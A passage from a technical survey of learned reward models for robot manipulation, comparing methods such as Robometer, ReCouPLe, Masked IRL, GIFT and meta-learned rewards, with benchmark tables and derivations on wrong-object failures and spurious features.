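Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, ran a test very close to the drawer example. Their reward model scores a single moment, seen from two cameras, against a written goal. The image and text encoders stay fixed, and only a small network on top learns. The text rescales and shifts this network's internal features. The team trained the model on pairs of moments from 24 tasks, using the simulator's reward to decide which moment was better. The tasks included opening a drawer, and the team held out closing one.

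Accuracy on pairs of moments fell from 93% for opening to 51% for closing, about the same as guessing. Within single trajectories, Krack and colleagues also measured Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It fell from 0.82 to 0.47 overall, and from 0.94 to 0.72 on expert runs.

They attribute the drop to the simulator. Its reward for closing the drawer is almost all-or-nothing, so the reward stays near zero throughout a random run while the model's prediction keeps changing. This explains part of the result, but they normally exclude pairs with nearly equal rewards when they measure accuracy. If they did so here, the remaining pairs really did differ in reward, and the model still got about half of them wrong.

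On an expert run, the model's reward peaked when the drawer closed, so the model hadn't simply learned that an open drawer is good. That rule would also have put most of the pairs in the wrong order. Earlier in the run, though, the reward fell as the arm moved away from the drawer's starting position, when it should have stayed level or risen. Krack and colleagues did not train a policy for closing the drawer. Their reinforcement learning used eight training tasks and added the learned reward to a signal for real success.

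VLP scored 96% on the same task, but it had more training tasks and an easier test. It compared whole videos of obviously different quality, whereas Rewarding DINO had to rank individual moments, many of them from random movement. An agent that learns from scratch begins with random movement, so Rewarding DINO's test is closer to what training requires.

### Asking a general vision-language model

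Another approach is to skip the preference model and get the labels from a general vision-language model. RL-VLM-F (2024) gave pairs of images and a task description to Gemini Pro or GPT-4V, then fitted an ordinary reward model to the answers. The resulting reward is still specific to one goal, so when the goal changes, the developer has the vision-language model label new pairs and fits a new reward. Only the vision-language model's understanding of the task has to transfer. Liu and colleagues object that such labels are not guaranteed to be accurate.

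According to *D&A* (2026), a general model asked to score a video against an instruction tends to give rising rewards whether or not the robot succeeds, as if the instruction biases its reading of the video. In the proposed remedy, one model describes the video without being given the instruction, and a second scores the description against an explicit criterion for success. This keeps the instruction from biasing the description, but the description may then omit the detail that determines success, such as which drawer moved.

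Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, compared three models on a robot searching for a laptop. Qwen reported success too early, mostly because it misidentified other things as the laptop. CLIP's scores were unrelated to progress. Nova Pro was the best of the three but sometimes produced a false spike, such as 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2. They reward the agent each time the score reaches a new maximum, so a single false 0.9 would eliminate almost all later rewards. To prevent this, they remove scores far above the median of neighbouring scores. They also use the model's scores only to prepare the agent's estimates of future reward, during the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps.

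The wording of the instruction can also matter. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, scored 2,390 real robot trajectories under 21,673 rewordings that kept the meaning. One model gave the same video 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When the rewording turned an action into a description of the result, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) to 60.7% of trajectories, GPT-5.1 to 30.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16.4%. For RoboReward, a model trained specifically to score robot videos, the figure was 8.6% in the smaller version and 11.4% in the larger.

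Inconsistent models also chose worse trajectories when used to pick the best of several, even if their average error was similar. But consistency isn't sufficient, since a model that ignored the instruction would also be consistent. A useful reward has to stay the same when only the wording changes, but it also has to change when the instruction names a different object, which RoboReward has trouble with.

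### General-purpose robot reward models

Some recent models aim to score any manipulation task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, with some human videos. The model predicts how far the task has advanced in each frame, whether it is complete, and which of two videos is better. Like VLP, it learns from mismatched instructions. The video that matches the instruction is labelled as better, and the other is labelled as making zero progress throughout. The model also learns from failed attempts, and from successful videos played partly backwards, which teach it that progress can be lost.

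The test videos came from three institutions and six kinds of robot or hand, three of them absent from the training data. Robometer's ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task had a Kendall's tau of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward. Learning from progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons produced most of the improvement, raising tau to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

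Liang and colleagues also trained policies on real robots with no extra labels. On one task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. They found that RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

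Evidence conflicts on how well Robometer follows the instruction. Its developers scored unseen videos against every instruction in a set, and the matching instructions scored clearly higher. *TOPReward* (2026) reports a similar test with 20 tasks, in which a reward that ignores the instruction would give the correct task 5% of its normalised score. Robometer gave it 14.9%, and TOPReward gave it 42.0%. TOPReward asks a general vision-language model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of "true" as the reward, without further training. The two tests used different videos. *TOPReward* also explains that this weakness can go unnoticed on successful demonstrations, where a score that ignores the instruction can still track progress very well.

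In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the largest independent comparison so far. They tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with labels for when each part of a task was achieved and when it was undone. The table gives three of their measures for some of the evaluators. "Final ranking" is Kendall's tau for the last score of each attempt. "Agreement with time" is how closely the score rises with elapsed time on successful videos, a common test in earlier work. "Detecting setbacks" is an F1 score, which is high only if the evaluator detects most setbacks and raises few false alarms.

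| Evaluator | Final ranking | Agreement with time | Detecting setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only, no video | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| TOPReward | 0.081 | 0.379 | 0.182 |
| RoboReward (4B) | 0.314 | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| Robometer | 0.473 | 0.832 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.572 | 0.915 | 0.252 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.646 | 0.929 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.695 | 0.898 | 0.366 |

Without special training, two of the strongest general models ranked finished attempts better than every dedicated reward model in the study. TOPReward, the better of the two at matching videos to instructions, was close to useless for ranking attempts at the same task. A score based only on elapsed time would agree perfectly with time, so high agreement is weak evidence that a model recognises progress.

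All of them were poor at noticing setbacks. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, with the questions posed as in the table, caught only about a quarter of them. General models noticed dropped objects far more often than misplaced ones. Dedicated models did somewhat better on wrong placements, but none caught more than half. A drop looks like a failure in any task, while a wrong placement looks like success unless the model checks it against the instruction. None of the interfaces tested could report that the camera hadn't shown the decisive moment.

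### The wrong drawer

A policy trained on such a reward can learn to act on the wrong object, and the usual checks may not reveal it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a simulated robot that was told to open the middle drawer. It did so in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer in 14.1%. They then trained it further with different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
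|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (8B) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged only by the success rate, Robometer would have appeared to be working. The policies behaved the same way on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the completion signal.

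Robometer's accuracy also looked good. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85.0% of the time. But when the robot failed by opening the upper drawer, that figure was 53.9%. These wrong-drawer failures made up only 17% of all failures. In the rest, the robot accomplished very little, and Robometer easily recognised them, with 91.4% accuracy. The overall figure is the weighted average, 0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% = 85.0%.

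Luo and colleagues then changed the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to videos in which the middle drawer opened. It detected drawer-opening but not which drawer the instruction meant. The way these models learn from mismatched instructions probably contributes to this. If the two videos come from different tasks in different scenes, the model can get the label right by matching "drawer" to a scene with a drawer, without using the word "middle". Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos of the same action applied to another object in the scene.

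Why did wrong-drawer failures increase when Robometer scored them slightly below successes? Their explanation starts from a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The best policy multiplies the initial probability of each trajectory by e^(r/β), where *r* is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. When the penalty is strong, the share p(c) of an outcome *c* changes at a rate of

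$$\frac{d\,\log p(c)}{d\,(1/\beta)} = \bar r_c - \bar r$$

where the first term on the right is the outcome's average reward and the second is the average over everything the policy does. An outcome becomes more frequent if it beats the average, and it doesn't have to beat success. Robometer's average was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which leaves about 0.18 for all other failures. So training turned those other failures into successes and wrong-drawer failures at nearly the same rate.

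A developer can therefore test for this before training by letting the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, labelling the ones that use the wrong object, and checking whether their average reward exceeds that of the attempts they would replace. Luo and colleagues tried this test in nine studies, and its predictions were right in all of them, including seven made before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube that sat next to a similar decoy, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube that was. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% when the decoy started in that position, and fell from 18% to zero when the cubes were swapped.

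The team also found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, a program copies the simulator's state, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the images again for Robometer to score. The upper drawer then appears in its original position, and the average reward for wrong-drawer failures falls from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as the completion signal. The fix works only for training in a simulator, and the program has to be told which object the instruction names because Robometer still can't identify it.

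## Using stated reasons and intent to pick out the features that matter

An instruction can name the right object and still leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose the task is "pick up the larger cube", and in every training comparison the larger cube is red and the smaller one blue. A reward for picking up the larger cube and a reward for picking up the red one both fit all the labels. The word "larger" doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because a reward model receives the instruction as a list of numbers and has to learn from the labels which property of the clip those numbers refer to. It can't learn this from the labels if size and colour always go together.

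Adding a second task does not necessarily stop a model from relying on colour. Suppose the larger cube is red in the picking task but blue when the task is to place it in a bin. No single colour fits both sets of labels, but a task-conditioned model can learn "red when picking, blue when placing", which fits them perfectly.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* proposes ReCouPLe, a method in which each preference label comes with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". Training is meant to make the stated reason account for the preference.

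### Splitting the score along the stated reason

ReCouPLe first turns everything into vectors. T5, a pre-trained language model that stays fixed, converts the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable network converts each step of a clip into a vector, and the sum over all steps is the clip's embedding φ(τ). The reward is the inner product of the clip and the task:

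$$r(\tau, \ell_{\text{task}}) = \phi(\tau)^\top \theta$$

The method then splits the clip's embedding into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

Taking the inner product of each part with θ splits the reward in the same way, into r∥ and r⊥.

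This example uses two-dimensional embeddings, though real ones have many more dimensions. Let θ = (1, 0) and ψ = (1, 1). Partway through training, clip A, in which the robot picks up the large red cube, has the embedding (4, 0). Clip B, with the small blue cube, has (1, 1). For A, the inner product with ψ is 4 and the squared length of ψ is 2, so the part along the reason is 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2) and the remainder is (2, −2). Each part has a reward of 2. B lies entirely along the reason, so the part along the reason has a reward of 1 and the remainder has a reward of 0.

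The totals, 4 and 1, are in the right order, but only 1 point of the 3-point gap comes from the stated reason. Suppose the other 2 points come from the colour red. If we swap the colours, the large blue cube scores 2 + 0 = 2 and the small red cube scores 1 + 2 = 3, so the model ranks the wrong cube higher.

Three terms in the loss push against this:

- **The reason loss** applies the Bradley–Terry formula to r∥ alone. The total gap of 3 predicts the label with a probability of 0.95, but the gap of 1 in r∥ gives only 0.73, so training keeps widening the gap along the reason.
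- **The consistency loss** has two versions. The equality version, ReCouPLe-EC, penalises the squared difference in r⊥ between the two clips, which is 4 here. The inequality version, ReCouPLe-IC, only asks for the gap in r∥ to exceed the gap in r⊥. It puts the two gaps into the same kind of formula, e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.27, and trains that number upwards. It also keeps the ordinary loss on the total reward.
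- **The ratio regulariser** adds a penalty when r∥ makes up more than a set fraction of |r∥| + |r⊥|. Without it, the network could move the whole reward into the direction of the reason.

One solution is to give both clips the same remainder, (2, −2). A stays at (4, 0) and B moves to (3, −1), for rewards of 4 and 3. The remainder can hold whatever the clips have in common, such as the robot picking something up. The gap between the rewards then comes entirely from the reason, so swapping the colours doesn't change it. The reasons are needed only in training, since afterwards the model scores a clip from its embedding and the task description.

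However, this arithmetic does not force ψ to represent size. The network learns what that direction encodes, and with only one task, encoding colour could lower every term just as well. Other tasks count against colour because they use the same reason with the colours reversed, so the same direction has to favour a large red cube in one task and a large blue cube in another. A network could still satisfy both by switching colours according to the task, but size is the simpler rule. ReCouPLe therefore depends on having tasks that share a reason but not the features that happen to coincide with it. All of its published colour tests meet this condition.

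### Swapping the colours

The main test uses ManiSkill, a robot simulator, with two cubes on a table. In training, the larger cube is always red when the task is to pick or pull it, and always blue when the task is to push or place it. Each pair compares a clip of the robot handling the larger cube with a clip of it handling the smaller one, and the stated reason for the preference is always that the cube is larger. In the version with camera images, the team trained the models on 500 pairs per task and then tested them with the colours swapped.

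| Reward model | Pick (two tasks) | Push (two tasks) | Pick (four tasks) | Push (four tasks) | Place (four tasks) | Pull (four tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 16.7% | 67.3% | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Reason as an extra loss | 29.0% | 81.3% | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 70.7% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 43.3% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

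The model given only a task description scored 16.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was mostly following colour. It had scored 87.0% on the same task with the original colours. Training it on four tasks instead of two, still without stated reasons, raised its accuracy to 53.3%, probably because colour had become a less convenient rule.

The second row separates the effect of having reasons from that of the projection. That model uses the same reward formula, with an additional loss that trains it to score the preferred clip higher on φ(τ)·ψ, but it doesn't restrict the rest of the embedding. With four tasks, it averaged 88.9%, compared with 70.5% for the task description alone and 98.5% for ReCouPLe-EC, so about two thirds of the improvement came from using the reasons. With two tasks, about 70% of the improvement came from the projection and its constraints.

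The gains were smaller when the model received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. With two tasks, accuracy on picking rose from 60.0% to 82.0% and on placing from 82.0% to 94.0%. With four tasks, average accuracy hardly changed, from 86.4% to 87.8%, and accuracy on pulling fell from 90.7% to 86.0%. Removing the consistency loss lowered the four-task average to 74.5%, which is worse than ignoring the reasons. Training the model to explain the preference with the reason is evidently not enough if it can still explain the preference with colour.

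Another test, in Meta-World, tied the preference to the background instead of the object. In one pushing task, the better clips had a blue background and the worse ones a grey background. In a similar task with a wall, the colours were reversed. After these backgrounds were swapped, the model with only task descriptions scored 36.7% and 22.7% on the two tasks. ReCouPLe-EC scored 71.3% and 76.0%, and ReCouPLe-IC scored 79.3% and 90.0%. The inequality version is meant for cases like this, where the raters' simulated reasons varied, with four possible reasons for one task and five for the other.

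### Carrying reasons to a new task

Stated reasons might also help with a new task if the same reasons apply to earlier tasks. The ReCouPLe team trained a model on three Meta-World tasks: pushing a puck to a goal, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and carrying it past a wall. The held-out task was picking up the puck and placing it with no wall in the way. The team hoped the model could treat this task as "carry past a wall" minus the difference between pushing with a wall and pushing without one. Some reasons, such as lifting the puck cleanly, apply with or without the wall.

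| Reward model | Push | Push past wall | Carry past wall | Pick and place (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 87.3% | 89.3% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Reason as an extra loss | 87.0% | 90.0% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 86.3% | 84.3% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% |

ReCouPLe did best on the new task, but the baseline's 54.7% is poor evidence of a failure to transfer. The baseline scored only 57.7% on carrying past a wall, the training task most like the new one, so it had learned little about carrying. The extra-loss model is a more informative comparison, because it matched ReCouPLe on that training task and still fell to 55.3% on the new one. Each task had 100 test pairs, so chance could easily shift each figure by about 5 points.

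All of these figures are far below VLP's 97.4% on held-out tasks, but the pairs were much harder to compare. The clips were random 32-step pieces of trajectories, and many came from the same scripted controller with different amounts of noise.

The team also used the learned rewards to score a fixed set of trajectories, then trained policies on them with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without further trial and error. On the new task, policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards did up to twice as well as those trained with the baselines' rewards. The ReCouPLe policies also succeeded more often when the cube colours were swapped, most noticeably in picking and pulling. Across the Meta-World experiments, reward accuracy outside the training conditions correlated strongly with policy success (0.924), although the comparison covered only four kinds of reward model.

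Offline training is a milder test of a learned reward than the retraining experiments by McKinney and colleagues. A policy that learns from stored trajectories has less opportunity to find strange behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, such as the spinning arm in Reacher. Nobody has yet shown that a ReCouPLe reward still works when a new policy explores freely while training on it.

### How many reasons, and in what words

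Writing a reason takes longer than picking a clip, so the method would be more practical if most labels didn't need one. In the two-task test with numerical inputs, the team gave reasons for only a quarter of the pairs and used the ordinary loss for the rest.

| Reward model | Pick, colours swapped | Place, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| ReCouPLe-EC, reasons for 25% of pairs | 78.3% | 94.0% |
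| ReCouPLe-EC, reasons for 50% of pairs | 76.7% | 94.7% |
| ReCouPLe-EC, reasons for all pairs | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe-EC, 16 wordings of the reason | 86.7% | 96.7% |

A quarter of the reasons, or 250 per task, gave most of the benefit. This makes sense when every reason is the same, because each repetition adds little. A dataset with dozens of different reasons would probably need a larger share.

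The 16 wordings included "object is larger", "red cube is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked". Accuracy rose slightly for the equality version and barely changed for the inequality version, so the method doesn't depend on one fixed phrase.

Reasons also helped more than extra labels. With 200 labels per task, ReCouPLe-EC scored 73.3% on picking, while the model with only a task description scored 69.3% with 2,000. Increasing the labels from 200 to 2,000 still helped the methods that used reasons. ReCouPLe-EC rose from 73.3% to 91.3%, and the extra-loss model from 54.0% to 76.0%.

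### Marking what is irrelevant

A person who says "stay away from the laptop" also implies that most other things in the room don't matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to make that implication explicit. The method learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons, but the ambiguity is the same. A demonstration of a robot arm carrying a mug around a laptop could reflect a preference for avoiding the laptop, staying close to a person, or simply moving along a curved path.

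The robot's state in their experiments is a list of 19 numbers: the position and rotation of its gripper, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. Learning takes three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and marks each as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The result is called a mask.
2. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward.
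3. It adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual loss for learning from demonstrations.

If m_j is the mask for number *j*, and s^(j) is the state with noise added to that number, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{j}\,(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell)-r(s\mid \ell)\,\big|$$

In the earlier example of a gripper pulling a drawer open, the labels fixed only the sum of two weights, *a* for the drawer's movement and *b* for the gripper's. If the mask marks the gripper's movement as irrelevant, noise between 0 and 1 changes the reward by *b*/2 on average, so the penalty is smallest when *b* = 0 and *a* makes up the whole sum. The noise supplies the missing cases in which the gripper moves and the drawer doesn't, so nobody has to record them.

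A simpler option is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. With perfect masks, this also beat a model that only received the instruction. With GPT-4o's masks it did poorly, because the model can't recover a number that was zeroed by mistake. If the number is only penalised, demonstrations that clearly show it matters can outweigh the penalty.

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues had a robot arm deliver a mug. Each simulated person could want the mug close to or far from the table, the laptop, their body and their face, and could have a preference about its tilt. Each of these five preferences could be positive, negative or absent, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 combinations, excluding the case with no preferences. They trained on 40 of these and then fine-tuned on 30 others before testing on new trajectories, so this test measured how quickly the models learned new preferences, not zero-shot transfer.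 A model without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match Masked IRL.

They tested transfer without fine-tuning on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. For each new preference, the learned reward picked the best trajectory from a fixed set. With masks supplied by GPT-4o, the gap between its pick and the actual best trajectory was 44.8% smaller than for the model without masks. With perfect masks, the gap was 59.4% smaller. The new preferences were new combinations of wishes about the same few objects. The method also needs someone to list and name the parts of the state, though MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* reports that the team plans to add cameras.

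Instructions are often vaguer than "stay away from the laptop". When a person just says "stay away", a second model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposes what the person was avoiding. In a test with six simple preferences, its proposals included the right one 76.4% of the time. The masks improved as well, but not in every respect:

| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
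|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Missing a relevant number is worse than marking an irrelevant one as relevant, because it trains the model to ignore something the person cares about. This error happened slightly more often after clarification. Marking an irrelevant number as relevant just leaves the model able to misuse it, as before.

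With clarified instructions, Masked IRL ordered trajectories for unseen preferences correctly 21.4% more often than the model without masks did with vague instructions. This somewhat overstates the gain a user could expect, because the team ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate run, which a user couldn't identify without already having the right answers.

### Translating new objects into old ones

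Masked IRL changes how the reward is learned. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the learned reward alone and change what it receives. Suppose a robot has learned to pack a paintbrush into a bag, and the table now holds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The old reward has no sensible score for any of them. GIFT proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-4o compares the person's demonstrations with default movements, such as the shortest path, and describes the intent behind the difference, for example "pack art supplies".
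2. It turns this intent into a question that groups objects, such as whether something is an art supply.
3. It matches each new object with a training object that plays the same role, or labels it a distractor. Here the clay becomes "paintbrush" and the other two become distractors.
4. The old reward scores the trajectory under the new labels, with all positions unchanged.

If f maps new states to old ones under the inferred intent ω̂, the reward for a new trajectory ξ′ is simply

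$$\tilde R(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) = R\big(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\big)$$

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks with more than 50 objects: keeping liquids away from things that water would damage, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a bag, and storing things in a drawer. They compared it with matching objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, and by asking GPT-4o for matches without giving it an intent. GIFT ranked pairs of trajectories correctly more often than the best of these, by 20% on the bag and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two.

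In tests on a real robot arm, GIFT packed the clay when the person wanted art supplies. Matching by appearance chose the dish scrubber, matching by description chose the toothbrush, and GPT-4o without an intent chose a salt shaker. When the person wanted valuables put away, GIFT chose an iPhone and matching by appearance chose a paper ring. When the intent was "store electronics", GIFT stored a headset and treated a valuable bracelet as a distractor, according to the *GIFT* project page.

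GIFT transfers a reward to new objects only when the goal stays the same. A person who wants books packed instead of art supplies has to demonstrate packing books first.

Amin and colleagues also give a bound on the error that the translation can introduce. Let K be the similarity between a new state and its match, from 0 to 1, and suppose the reward never differs between two states by more than L(1 − K). Then

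$$\big|\tilde R(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) - R(\xi')\big| \;\le\; L\sum_t \big(1-K_t\big)$$

This is less reassuring than it looks, because the second term on the left isn't what the person wants. It is the score the old reward would have given the new objects directly, the unreliable score that GIFT is meant to replace. K also depends on the inferred intent. The implementation sets K = 1 for a match, so a confident match based on the wrong intent has a bound of zero.

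### Incomplete reasons and mistaken intent

No person wrote any of ReCouPLe's reasons. The cube tests used one true sentence and its paraphrases. For the puck tasks, a program chose from 15 sentences, each tied to a component of Meta-World's hand-written reward. It usually chose a sentence for the component that most favoured the preferred clip, but occasionally chose one for a minor component or one on which the preferred clip was worse. If the clip was ahead by 2 on one component and behind by 1 on the other, the program would cite the second about 5% of the time. This imitates a slightly careless rater, but not one who is systematically wrong. All the tests were in simulation.

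Raters are likely to leave out some of their reasons. Suppose a rater prefers a clip because the robot picks up the larger cube and doesn't knock the other one over, but mentions only the size. The equality version of ReCouPLe treats everything outside the stated reason as a coincidence and trains the model to score it equally in both clips, so the model learns not to penalise knocking over a cube. A plain preference label would have counted weakly against it. The inequality version is safer because it lets other differences count, as long as they count for less than the stated reason.

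False reasons could do more damage. If a rater chooses an object for its size but says "because it's the red one", ReCouPLe would follow the stated reason and suppress the evidence for size. The experiments removed or reworded reasons but did not include consistently false ones, so it is unknown how quickly accuracy would fall.

A language model that infers intent from a demonstration must still choose among several intents that fit it. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits "pack art supplies", "pack painting supplies" and "pack the paintbrush", but only the first includes clay. GIFT instructs GPT-4o to use categories and avoid naming particular objects, so it will tend to generalise too far for a person who wants only the paintbrush. Amin and colleagues list as limitations that intents can vary in their level of abstraction and that the system cannot abstain when it is unsure. Their check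 of the inferred intents was also lenient, since it showed only that they were closer in wording to the true intent than a generic statement such as "the human prefers to move objects".

The robot could instead ask for the demonstrations it needs. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method in which the robot identifies features that the demonstrations covered too thinly, describes its uncertainty in words, and requests demonstrations to fill the gap. In a simulated table-top task and a user study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the person's reward significantly better than random requests or passive data collection. In the paintbrush example, one more demonstration with clay on the table would rule out at least one of the three intents.

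## Reusing preference labels from earlier tasks

One more demonstration with clay on the table helps because it is evidence about the new task. Preference labels can also provide such evidence. A developer can take a reward model trained on earlier tasks, called source tasks, and adjust it with a few labels from the new one, called the target task. Inferring the target labels from the source labels takes less work, because no new labels are collected, but it is riskier. Neither approach needs a written description of the task or a reason for each preference.

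### Adapting a reward model with a few new labels

Hejna and Sadigh use meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. Ordinary pre-training looks for parameters ψ that fit all the old tasks at once. Their algorithm, MAML, looks for parameters that fit each old task well after a small update on that task's labels. If D_i is the set of labels for task *i* and L is the cross-entropy loss, each step of pre-training is

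$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_\psi \sum_{i} L\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

The expression inside the outer L is the model after one adaptation step of size α on task *i*. The outer step, of size β, moves the starting point ψ so that the adapted models fit better.

The drawer example shows how meta-learning differs from pooling labels. Let *d* be the score of an open drawer minus the score of a shut one. Pooling equal numbers of opening and closing labels gives *d* = 0, which is useless as a reward but a good starting point for MAML. With α = 2, one update on opening labels moves *d* to 1, one update on closing labels moves it to −1, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 either way. Starting from *d* = 1 would be worse, because one update would bring the loss to 0.19 for opening and 0.49 for closing, an average of 0.34. Meta-learning can cope with opposed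 goals because it uses the new labels to identify which goal applies.

While training a policy on the target task, the method collects labels at intervals. It keeps three reward models and mainly collects labels for pairs on which their predictions differ. After each batch of labels, it resets the reward models to their pre-trained parameters and adapts them again to all the labels collected so far. A version without the reset did worse, though usually still better than PEBBLE, which uses no earlier tasks.

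Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained a reward model on 10 Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others with scripted labels. They allowed 200 labels for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. These budgets were 20 times smaller than the largest ones in the original PEBBLE experiments. The final policies did as well as policies trained on the true reward on every task except pressing the button. PEBBLE couldn't learn a meaningful policy from so few labels.

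A person can realistically provide this many labels. One experienced rater used 64 labels for closing a window and 100 for closing a door, and each session took an hour or less, including the robot's training. With the same number of labels, PEBBLE failed to learn to close the window. It made some progress on the door, probably because a robot can shut a door by slamming its arm into it. The pre-trained reward, shaped by earlier tasks, favoured grasping the handle first, which was unnecessary here. Hejna and Sadigh think pre-training constrained the new reward too much in this case. They expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

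Hejna and Sadigh probably tested the method on goals opposed to some of its training goals. The benchmark's standard ten-task set, as listed in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024), includes opening a door and closing a drawer for training, and closing a door and opening a drawer for testing. They changed the set slightly but still used both of those test tasks, and the method succeeded at both.

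Adapting a model to a few labels can also damage what it does well. *FLoRA* (2025) studies robots that should keep doing the same task but in a style the user prefers. Recent adaptation methods severely degraded the original reward when they had few labels. FLoRA avoids this by keeping the original parameters fixed and learning a small correction to them, often from fewer than 100 labels. In language models, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies meta-learning to individual users, who each supply only a few comparisons.

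### How many labels the pre-training used

Later papers disagree about the cost of Hejna and Sadigh's pre-training. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, put it at 1.5 million labels, while Wang and colleagues put it at roughly ten thousand across ten tasks. The appendix to the original paper settles the matter. For each of the 10 tasks, there were 25 arrangements of the objects, and for each arrangement 6,000 labelled pairs:

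$$10 \times 25 \times 6{,}000 = 1{,}500{,}000$$

The higher figure is right, and the lower one is too small by a factor of 150.

A script generated these 1.5 million labels, so they took no rater time. At the pace of the 2017 raters, people would need between 1,250 and 2,080 hours to provide them. The twentyfold saving counts only labels for the target task. On the hardest of the six tasks, the method saves about 47,500 of the 50,000 labels PEBBLE originally used. If people had to supply all the labels, it would take 32 tasks of that difficulty to save more labels than pre-training used. The method may need far fewer than 1.5 million, though. For a simpler task, moving an arm's tip to a target, pre-training used 48,000.

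### Inferring labels by matching clips

PEARL needs no labels from the target task at all, which makes it a zero-shot method. (Its first author also led the later work on VLP.) It starts from the idea that clips of one task stand in certain relations to each other. Two good attempts may look alike, for instance, and both may look quite unlike a failure. If the clips of a new task show the same pattern, the old labels might carry over. The method works as follows:

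1. Measure the distance between every two clips of the source task, and between every two clips of the target task. PEARL never measures the distance from a source clip to a target clip, so the two tasks can describe their states differently, although the robot's actions must be the same.
2. Find the matching between the two sets of clips that best preserves these distances.
3. For each pair of target clips, look up the source clips that match them and copy their label.
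4. Fit a reward model to the copied labels, and train a policy on it from stored data.

The second step minimises a quantity called the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. It belongs to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. If x_i are the source clips and y_j the target clips, PEARL chooses the matrix T that minimises

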